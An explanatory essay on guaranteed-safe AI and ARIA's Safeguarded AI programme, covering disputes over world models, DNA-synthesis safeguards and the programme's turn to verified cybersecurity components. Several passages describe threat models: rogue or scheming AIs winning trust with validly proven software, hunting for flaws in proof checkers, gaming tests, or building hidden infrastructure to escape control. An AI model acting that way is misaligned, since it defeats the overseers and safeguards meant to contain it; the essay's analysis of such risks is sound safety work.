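A commenter who strongly supports programs that carry their own proofs could imagine proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the commenter asked how anyone would specify that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet.

To prove that a program is safe from the outside world, the prover needs the program's code and can assume that outsiders may send it any input. To prove that the program won't harm the outside world, however, the prover needs to know about every system it might reach, including flaws that nobody has found.

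A sound overapproximation doesn't solve this, because only a program that sends nothing would pass. Nobody knows what is on every server, so the model has to include any server that might exist, and for any message, some possible server would crash on receiving it.

The same problem came up in the comments on the post where Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues announced their framework. The main sceptic was probably Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and the main defender was probably Joar Skalse, the paper's second author. The sceptic argued that making a world model conservative gains little, because the model must still distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw, or "we'd never be able to run any code".

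Omohundro would verify the servers instead. If a server provably handles every possible message, nobody has to prove that a particular program's messages won't harm it. He described his goal as "making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks". This replaces one guarantee about everything an AI might damage with many narrower ones, each protecting only a particular target that somebody has rebuilt. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could also build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, underground or off the planet. Omohundro called this "potentially huge" and hoped that networks of provably trustworthy sensors might help.

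### Models that are loose on purpose

Ammann answers the argument about data by saying that a model can be inexact and still be right. For example, a model may only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and that limit can be correct even if nobody knows the temperature. Complete data about the starting state matters much less for a model that only sets limits than for one that predicts one exact future.

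Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. Suppose the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the weight's total energy is at most 2 joules. The energy stored in a spring stretched by x metres is ½ × 100 × x², which can't exceed 2, so the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from its resting point. This limit holds as long as nothing adds energy, and proving it doesn't require knowing where the weight started or calculating its path.

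Finding a sound limit is easy unless it also has to be tight enough to use. "The temperature stays below 10,000 degrees" is a sound claim about almost any building, but it doesn't help protect the people inside. The spring has a usable limit because physicists know a quantity that stays constant. A commenter doubted that anything as neat exists for a large neural network. Omohundro accepted that such systems are hard to predict in detail, and would instead constrain what they can do.

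One of Ammann's own examples shows the opposite fault. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, and the trained robot beat most of the people it was designed to play. The model was clearly useful, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified a limit on its error. She would rely on a monitor and a backup controller to catch the model's mistakes.

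### People who may do anything

Some advocates would treat people the same way, as free to do anything within a set of possible actions. This already works in cryptography, where a proof that an encryption protocol is secure can cover whatever messages its users send, so nobody has to predict them. The defender who commented on the post by Dalrymple and colleagues used this example, and thought people might also be able to prove, without modelling the rest of the world in much detail, that an AI never tampers with a certain sensor.

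In both cases the method protects a machine. It is much less useful when safety depends on what people do. Suppose a pedestrian is standing one metre from a car's lane and may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. She could be in the lane in half a second. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² and must stop within that time can't travel faster than 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. The model is sound as long as nobody runs, but a car that followed it would have to drive this slowly along every shopping street.

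Engineers could let a self-driving car travel at normal speed by assuming that people on the pavement stay there. Any proof of safety would then depend on an assumption that is usually but not always true.

There is a limit to how fast a person can walk, but nobody knows a comparable limit on how far an argument can change someone's mind. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how she would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. One proposal is to forbid an AI from influencing people's minds except through the agreed results of its work. A critic replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly. For example, an AI that only designs street plans affects which residents meet each other, even though it never speaks to them.

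### Short theories with long consequences

Dalrymple says critics often mistake a world model for a simulator. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, he told The Cognitive Revolution, but a model might still let someone prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. The spring is a simpler example, since the limit on its movement comes from an argument about energy, not a simulation.

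Dalrymple also expects the model's assumptions to be short enough for people to audit. Scientists have succeeded for centuries by looking for simple theories, and he thinks the known ones are already right at the scale of human infrastructure. Engineering designs can be much more complex. A graphics chip has billions of components, and he expects a superintelligence's solutions, and the proofs that they work, to be too complex for people to understand. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the assumptions with help from AI.

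A short theory can have consequences nobody can work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a player with about 30 possible moves each turn has about 24 million ways to play the next five moves against a fixed opponent, and about 6 × 10^14 ways to play the next ten.

Physics has the same problem. In a comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro argued that known physics fully covers everyday life. A commenter replied that someone who knew only quantum field theory, the basic theory of particles and forces, could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Engineers move between scales using approximations, which they choose for each application and often fit to experiments. The auditors would therefore have to check all those approximations and the conditions under which each one holds, and a document listing them would be much longer than the laws of physics. Another commenter defended the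 completeness of known physics but said they probably agreed that it didn't solve the problems with formal verification.

Dalrymple proposes handling hard calculations by having an AI guess the answer and then checking it. The equations for airflow, for example, are short but very hard to solve. If a neural network generates a possible solution, a checker can substitute it into the equations and measure how far it is from satisfying them.

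How much this helps depends on the system. When a cup of coffee cools in a room, which is a stable system, an answer that nearly satisfies the equations stays close to the true temperature. In a chaotic system, small errors grow. If they doubled every two days, an error of a thousandth of a degree could reach 33 degrees in a month, so the candidate could almost satisfy the equations at every moment and still be useless as a forecast. Dalrymple would ask only for a limit on some bad outcome, but somebody still has to find an argument for that limit, like the one about energy, that holds even when small errors grow.

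### How much the model has to know

The defender thought a world model needed to predict only the variables in the safety specification, for the kinds of output the AI might produce. Most safety questions, on this view, don't require detailed predictions. You can be almost certain that a building picked at random has a door and a roof, even though your chance of guessing its floor plan may be below one in a million.

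The sceptic replied that a safety variable can depend on almost anything. Whether a town will have clean water next year is a yes-or-no question, but the answer may depend on pumps, strikes, an election and the price of chlorine. These factors can still affect the outcome if the specification leaves them out. The sceptic expected a good enough model to need nearly as much intelligence as the AI it was meant to check, and thought people would probably fail to build one by hand even with vast amounts of AI labour.

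They also disagreed about Bengio's proposal to have an AI consider many explanations of its data at once. The defender argued that an ordinary neural network often settles on one pattern and applies it too confidently, as when a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tank learned to distinguish day from night instead. A system that considered several explanations could detect when they conflicted about a new situation. The sceptic expected a group of ordinary networks to do about as well, and worried that so much caution would prevent action: "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?"

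The sceptic argued that if a model takes too much computation to run on many inputs, people will struggle to prove anything about its predictions. The spring is a counterexample, but only because its physics is so orderly. The defender's example was a chess-playing AI. A network could learn the rules of chess far more easily than good play, and a verifier could then try to prove that the AI won't lose within a certain number of moves. Such a proof would cover strategies that human testers never thought of. But the defender conceded that the learned rules would contain some errors and that the chess AI might aim for them. By the count above, the verifier would also have to check about 30 times as many possibilities for each extra move, unless it found a shortcut.

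The sceptic then asked for an interesting case that existing tools can't verify but a new world model could. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. The defender acknowledged that nobody has such a model, though AI might help people build one fairly soon. Engineers can already analyse the defender's other real-world examples, such as ciphers and earthquake-proof bridges. So the defender showed that a model can leave out a great deal and still be useful, but not that this holds for the threats where Dickson and the maximalists agree guarantees matter most.

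### A worked example: DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesis machine turns a sequence of letters on a computer into real DNA. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested proving that the risk of harm from a sequence stays below a conservative limit. Dickson chose this proposal as a test of the whole approach.

He claimed that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and even if each were as simple as that one, simulating them for a year would take about 10^18 times as much computation. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said such proofs would also require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and quantum chemistry.

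Dickson's claim depends on the word "precisely". Without simulating anything, a virologist would expect a close relative of smallpox to be dangerous. But that judgement is based on resemblance and gives no guarantee about a virus unlike any known one.

Ammann proposes a sound overapproximation instead. Viruses can reproduce only inside cells, so one that can't enter human cells can't infect people. Her test checks whether any pair of a protein encoded by the virus's genes and a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. The model needs to cover only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body.

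Suppose a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 surface proteins. That makes 90,000 pairs, a manageable number. But to be sound, the test must treat every doubtful pair as dangerous. If it wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and these errors are independent, a harmless virus will set off nine false alarms on average, and only about one harmless virus in 8,000 will pass. To approve 90% of them, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless pair in 850,000.

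The model would also need to include more than Ammann lists. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that included only the proteins could classify influenza as harmless. Dengue virus can enter some immune cells with the help of the patient's own antibodies, which a model of only the virus and the membrane would leave out. Viruses also mutate. A genome of 10,000 letters has 30,000 variants that differ by one letter and about 450 million that differ by two, and one of them may enter cells that the original could not. Engineers could add the sugars, antibodies and mutants to the test, but each addition would create more chances for a false alarm.

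Ammann accepts that her test would forbid some useful gene therapies, many of which use a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells. It would also forbid live vaccines, such as the measles vaccine, because the weakened virus has to infect cells to work. The guarantee now covers only viruses that infect people, so a virus that destroyed wheat crops would pass.

She has a plan for letting some of the useful sequences through. For each fragment that could help a virus enter cells, researchers would look for an antibody that blocks it. The machines would refuse to make only the fragments that had no known antibody. Health services would monitor the environment for all the dangerous fragments and, when one appeared, make the antibody that blocks it. Ammann says this is beyond present abilities. Safety would also depend on the antibody working in patients and reaching them in time,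 not just on a fact about the sequence.

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed a system to work out which sequences are safe. In their proposal, a biosafety board would decide that and cryptographically sign each sequence it approved, and the machine would make only signed sequences. The machine's hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it.

Engineers could write this specification now, because it involves only signatures and not disease. But if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the theorem will still be true. The list would also slow research. There are more than 10^60 possible sequences of 100 letters, so most new designs won't be on the list, and a laboratory that wants to try 1,000 versions of a protein will need 1,000 signatures. The board could approve whole families of sequences at once, but then somebody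 would have to show that every member of a family is safe, which again depends on biology.

The board would also have to consider what people could assemble from the DNA fragments it approved, as well as what each fragment does alone. Dickson cites work in which researchers built an infectious horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic fragments. Omohundro himself notes that anyone can buy a synthesis machine with no such controls for a few thousand dollars.

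The original proposal was to prove that a sequence won't harm people. Ammann reduced this to proving that a virus can't enter human cells, and Omohundro reduced it further to proving that a machine checks signatures. Each version is easier to achieve and guarantees less than the one before. The last is a component guarantee, and an incrementalist could start work on it without settling the disputes about world models.

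### The theory of large world models

Dalrymple agrees with his critics about what is difficult. In an earlier online discussion, he called a framework for combining models of different kinds "the hard part" and said he didn't expect existing methods of checking models to scale well.

In July 2026 Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a thesis of several hundred pages setting out the theory was due for publication in September. The theory is meant to let people join the different kinds of mathematical model used by engineers, chemists and economists, at several scales, and prove things about the result. Nobody could use any of it for modelling then, but people had begun to write software, and he expected useful tools at the end of 2027.

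One piece of the mathematics, Capucci and Myers's work on combining certificates of stability, is already public. Early code also exists for Kolm, a combined proof checker and shared database. It is meant to let a very large number of AIs build one enormous proof together, and to check each piece as it arrives. Its developers plan to make it accept proofs checked in Lean and to let Lean users call it.

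Kolm addresses the size of the proofs, and AI has already made proofs much easier to produce. The modelling theory addresses the harder problem, but a language for combining models doesn't supply the models, so somebody still has to find limits for each part that are both true and tight. Dalrymple thinks people can do this for supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids. These are mostly physical systems, and he considers it lucky that so much critical infrastructure is well defined. His list includes no system that works mainly by changing what people believe.

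## Why the Safeguarded AI programme turned from general guarantees to components

Much of the theory Dalrymple is counting on comes from Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme he designed at ARIA. It began in mid-2024, aiming at something close to an end-to-end guarantee, and finishes at the end of 2027. About halfway through, ARIA turned the programme's applied work towards cybersecurity. It attributed the change to a revised view of how much time was left and of whether rival companies and countries would ever agree to use the method, rather than to any failure of the mathematics.

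### The plan of 2024

According to the thesis ARIA published in May 2026 to replace the first version, ARIA originally set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade people that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

ARIA divided the work among three groups. Theorists and programmers would develop the modelling languages and proof tools. A nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Other teams would build gatekeepers for particular industries. According to ARIA's funding page, the nonprofit had to meet strict standards of governance and security, and up to five teams would spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA wanted the winning team to work from the start of 2026 until the programme ended.

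The industry teams began with small studies. The University of Oxford (2025) described one led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, who planned to give numerical guarantees for AI that runs business processes. They use PRISM, a verification tool for systems that involve chance. Suppose an insurer's AI sends 20% of claims back for more documents, and each decision is independent of the last. The chance that a claim goes back three times in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A tool like PRISM can do such calculations for processes with far more steps and branches, and compare the result with the insurer's limit.

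### What ARIA cancelled

ARIA dropped the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, which tests AI's abilities, were consistent with this. He had come to think that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills that the nonprofit was supposed to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised that this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. The money went to the tools instead.

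ARIA then cancelled the second phase of industry projects, in which teams would have applied gatekeepers to physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, these projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, an assumption ARIA considered false by early 2026. A safer interface for a few industries does little to reduce the general danger if anyone can use a powerful model through an ordinary chat interface.

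By May 2026 Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become the programme's technical adviser. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began. Her essay had argued for many narrow guarantees about physical systems, each with its own world model, but the programme has postponed most of these.

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, had meanwhile become ARIA's chief executive. Her appointment may have contributed to the new interest in verified software. ARIA doesn't say so, although Dalrymple cited HACMS when he explained the change.

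### Time and agreement

The May thesis gives two reasons for the new direction, each supporting a different decision: AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

Faster AI progress is a good reason not to pay a nonprofit for skills that commercial models will have anyway. It is also a reason, though a less obvious one, to retreat from general guarantees. Better AI writes proofs faster, but faster progress also leaves less time before the proofs are needed. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that when he sketched the Open Agency Architecture in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. People called this wildly optimistic, and Connor Leahy, another prominent voice on AI risk, said it would take 30 to 60 years. Dalrymple now thinks even 2027 to 2032 is "kind of too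 late", because a strategy for stopping anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence would need to be ready already.

Dalrymple's estimate covered a whole working method. He now expects some useful modelling tools at the end of 2027. Engineers would still have to build world models with these tools, and people would have to audit the models, before a gatekeeper could check anything against those models.

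The lack of agreement matters because if powerful AI is supposed to act only through gatekeepers, one company with enough computing power would expose everyone to its AI by ignoring the rule. By contrast, a gatekeeper on a power grid protects that grid even if nobody else uses one.

So a gatekeeper can't become a worldwide rule without agreement, but an electricity company could still use one. The May thesis still estimates that such products for energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials could bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. ARIA stopped funding their next phase because it had wanted them largely as a demonstration and no longer expected the audience to act on it.

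### Why Dalrymple gave up on agreement

Dalrymple says that all his work from 2022 to 2025 was based on the premise that researchers would find a safe way to use AI, and that every player with enough computing power to be dangerous would then adopt it or something equivalent. In the July interview he said he still thinks finding a safe way is technically feasible, but he no longer believes that all those players would adopt it or an equivalent.

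Dalrymple's explanation centres on chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced processors, so the countries that control their export have some power over who can train the largest models. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that China had a large secret project to end its dependence on these machines. Dalrymple argues that the project undermines a slowdown whether or not it succeeds, because Chinese leaders have less reason to accept limits now if they think it could succeed.

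He also thinks governments and companies believe AI is less dangerous than they did in 2024. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a country values unrestricted AI at 10 if all goes well, a catastrophe at −100, and AI used only through gatekeepers at a safe 2. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, unrestricted AI is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45,

and the country would much prefer that everyone accept the restriction. At 5% the same sum gives

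0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

which is better than 2. The country would now rather race even if it could be certain that all its rivals would stop. With these invented values, its preference switches at a risk of about 7%.

If two countries both want limits but each suspects the other of cheating, a proof about what a data centre has done could reassure them, as Ammann has suggested. Such a proof would not help if neither country wanted limits, and Dalrymple claims that some of the main players now do not want them.

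He leaves two possibilities open. A disaster that was clearly more than misuse could change people's minds, though he thinks such a disaster is unlikely. The United States and China could also agree to offer their most capable models only to vetted organisations, because both could keep that promise and continue racing. Nathan Labenz, who was interviewing him, suspected that his own view of cooperation was more optimistic.

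### Signs of agreement since

Events later in 2026 partly support Labenz. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

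Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) then proposed laws requiring the leading developers to assess risks, admit outside testers, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

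On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

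These proposals weaken Dalrymple's argument about companies. He thought many players would rather race than slow down together, but several of the people running the race have now asked for help slowing it. The proposals do less to weaken his argument about China, because the laws Amodei proposes would bind American developers and the letter was addressed to Washington. The Compact could matter more, since China belongs to the G20, but Britain has yet to negotiate it.

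None of the three proposals would create a gatekeeper regime or require a world model or a mathematical specification of harm. A gatekeeper would block any action that nobody had proved safe, even if testers had found nothing wrong. Under Amodei's plan, testers examine a model, and the government may step in if they find something alarming.

They might give people who want to build those things a little more time. Four 90-day waits in a row would delay AI by about a year, and Dalrymple's first tools are a year away.

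### What AIs could prove to each other

Dalrymple bases his new plan on the expectation that there will be both rogue AIs and many well-behaved ones. He argues that good AIs are all good in the same way, while rogue AIs go wrong in different ways, so the good ones should be able to form a much stronger coalition, "but only if they can actually prove things to each other". He expects AIs to be the main users of the programme's tools.

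Suppose an AI that protects a hospital's computers offers a traffic filter to an AI that protects a water company's. The water company's AI cannot tell whether the hospital's AI is honest. But if the filter comes with a proof that it never sends data outside the company, the water company's AI can check the proof and install the filter, and the guarantee would hold even if the hospital's AI were rogue.

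A rogue AI could also offer harmless software with a valid proof in order to win trust, since the proof shows something about the software, not about who sent it. Nobody has a specification of a good AI to prove anything against, so a coalition would need some other way to decide which members to trust with decisions that no proof covers. According to the May thesis, whoever receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it is about the system actually running. ARIA hopes cryptography can help, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

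The coalition also works only if enough powerful AIs are good. The gatekeeper in the 2024 plan was designed not to need this, because it made no difference whether the AI that found a proof was scheming. Dalrymple is confident that enough powerful AIs will be good, and he has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to under 5%. But part of his evidence is his own long conversations with the models, and he concedes that he "can't even transfer" it to anyone else.

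ARIA describes its aim more cautiously, as making society resilient. One of its open questions is whether to assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The answer matters less for a verified firewall than for a coalition, because the firewall will still block whatever it was specified to block even if Dalrymple is wrong about good AIs.

### The cybersecurity teams

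In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now send much of that traffic over the internet, where attackers can reach it. He also wanted results sooner, and software gives much faster feedback than physical infrastructure. The idea reappeared in the May 2026 call as the WireGuard control plane.

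The call offered £20 million in total, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each of three to six building teams and £2–3 million for one team of attackers. ARIA expected a typical building team to have two to four people and wants each team to work through increasingly ambitious targets. Three people working for 15 months come to less than four person-years, a small fraction of what the seL4 proof took. AI is supposed to make up the difference. ARIA suggested budgeting up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle. About seven cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so computing could cost £1.4 million, or roughly half of a building team's award.

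In October 2026 ARIA's programme page listed eight funded projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight building teams at the planned rates would cost £20–28 million, excluding funding for the attackers, so ARIA has either raised the budget, made smaller awards, or counted the attackers as one of the eight. ARIA is also looking for more teams and now reviews proposals every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the next deadline.

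No results seem to be public yet. A team that started on 1 September would have finished its first cycle in late October and would finish its second just before Christmas. ARIA plans a workshop after the third cycle, which would be in February 2027 on that schedule.

When results come, how much they show will depend partly on how hard the attackers tried. ARIA had planned for the attackers to deal with three to five building teams in the same week of each cycle. With seven or eight teams, each component would get less of their attention, so surviving the week would be weaker evidence that it is secure.

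ARIA's call describes adoption as the programme's "ultimate test of success". Adoption is much easier to obtain than the worldwide agreement the 2024 plan needed. A single water company can make itself safer immediately by installing a verified gateway, without needing agreement from countries such as China.

Some of the components ARIA wants would also be useful to maximalists, because a gatekeeper would need them to be sound. In its call, ARIA invites work on the systems that run AI models, where a flaw could let someone steal a model's weights or tamper with its output. It also invites work on proof checkers, because it expects AI to search relentlessly for mistakes in them.

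### One toolkit for two purposes

The part of the programme that ARIA expanded, the toolkit, was always meant to support general guarantees. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 projects on the toolkit's theory, 15 of them still active. Together they are meant to produce a single dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates.

The May thesis compares this to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to the SQL databases that most businesses use. Codd's model gave people one way to describe and query many kinds of data. ARIA wants one foundation that lets people combine an engineer's differential equations, an economist's probabilities and a programmer's code in the same model.

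The languages would also allow specifications that compare an action with doing nothing. Suppose a grid has a 3 in a million chance of a blackout tomorrow if an AI takes no action. A limit of 1 in a million would reject every plan that didn't improve the grid, including one that was harmless but unrelated to blackouts. A specification could instead allow the AI to add at most 1 in a million to the existing risk, so a plan would pass if it kept the total at or below 4 in a million. The AI would then be responsible only for what it changes, though someone would still have to model what would happen if it did nothing.

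ARIA wants Kolm, the proof database that many AIs would share, to store the definitions and theorems themselves and to accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. Programmers usually keep proofs in text files, but if two people edit the same file, their software compares the text and may miss a conflict in meaning.

For example, one AI might prove that a pipe never carries more than 100 litres a second, while another, working on its own copy, corrects the pump's maximum output from 90 litres to 120. When they merge their work, the database should identify the theorem that no longer holds, without having to recheck all the unrelated ones. It would also keep failed attempts, so that other AIs could see what had already been tried.

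Importing theorems from Lean without rechecking them will save Kolm's developers a great deal of work, but it adds Lean's kernel to the trusted computing base of everything built on those theorems. The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 could have let false theorems into Kolm this way.

The database works the same way whether a theorem is about a firewall or a power grid, so in principle the toolkit can serve both incrementalists and maximalists. The cybersecurity projects may not show that it does. ARIA expects its attackers to deal with several different proof systems, which suggests that the teams may choose their own. If they all succeed with Lean and other existing tools, that will be good evidence for verified components but won't show whether the toolkit works. The teams will probably use existing tools, because the projects end in November 2027 and Dalrymple expects useful modelling tools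 only at the end of that year.

A better test would combine the two kinds of work. A proof about the water company's gateway would show that only authorised devices can send commands, and a proof about its pump controller would show that authorised commands keep the pressure below 10 bar. If engineers could state both in one language and combine them, they could guarantee that the pressure stays below 10 bar whatever an outsider on the network does. The guarantee would be small, but it would connect a software component to a world model, which existing proofs about software don't do.

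ARIA will release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple hopes the leading AI companies will train their models on it. A proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. The companies would get demanding exercises, and ARIA would get models that are better at using its tools. In 2024 ARIA intended to pay a carefully governed nonprofit to develop that ability. It now relies on the companies whose rapid progress disrupted its plans. The exercises may also make their models more capable in other ways.

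### Abandoned or postponed

The 2024 plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The May thesis has no plan to win that agreement. The closest it comes is a hope that working examples will gradually change what regulators, engineers and safety researchers believe is achievable. ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged, but that is hard to accept as a description of the political aim.

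ARIA has postponed the technical aim. In the May thesis, it expects to move from software to hardware, then to embedded devices, and then to energy, transport and medicine. It still funds a language that could describe these areas, which suggests that it wants more than secure software.

ARIA's work on components aims at resilience, which is a different goal from an end-to-end guarantee. A society whose critical systems resist attack has less to fear from a rogue AI, and a verified gateway protects people even if governments never reach an agreement. But securing every gateway in Britain would not prove what any AI will do to the people it talks to.

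The programme's turn to components doesn't settle the dispute. ARIA cancelled the gatekeeper demonstrations before anyone had run them at full scale, so it is unknown whether they would have worked. It chose components because they could help soon and without a treaty, and neither reason shows that components lead to more general guarantees.

It is uncertain whether ARIA itself will return to physical systems. The May thesis leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. Work under the cybersecurity call began about three and a half months after the call opened. At that pace, a call opening on 1 January 2027 would leave teams about eight months before the programme ends, and they would spend nearly all of that time waiting for the modelling tools.
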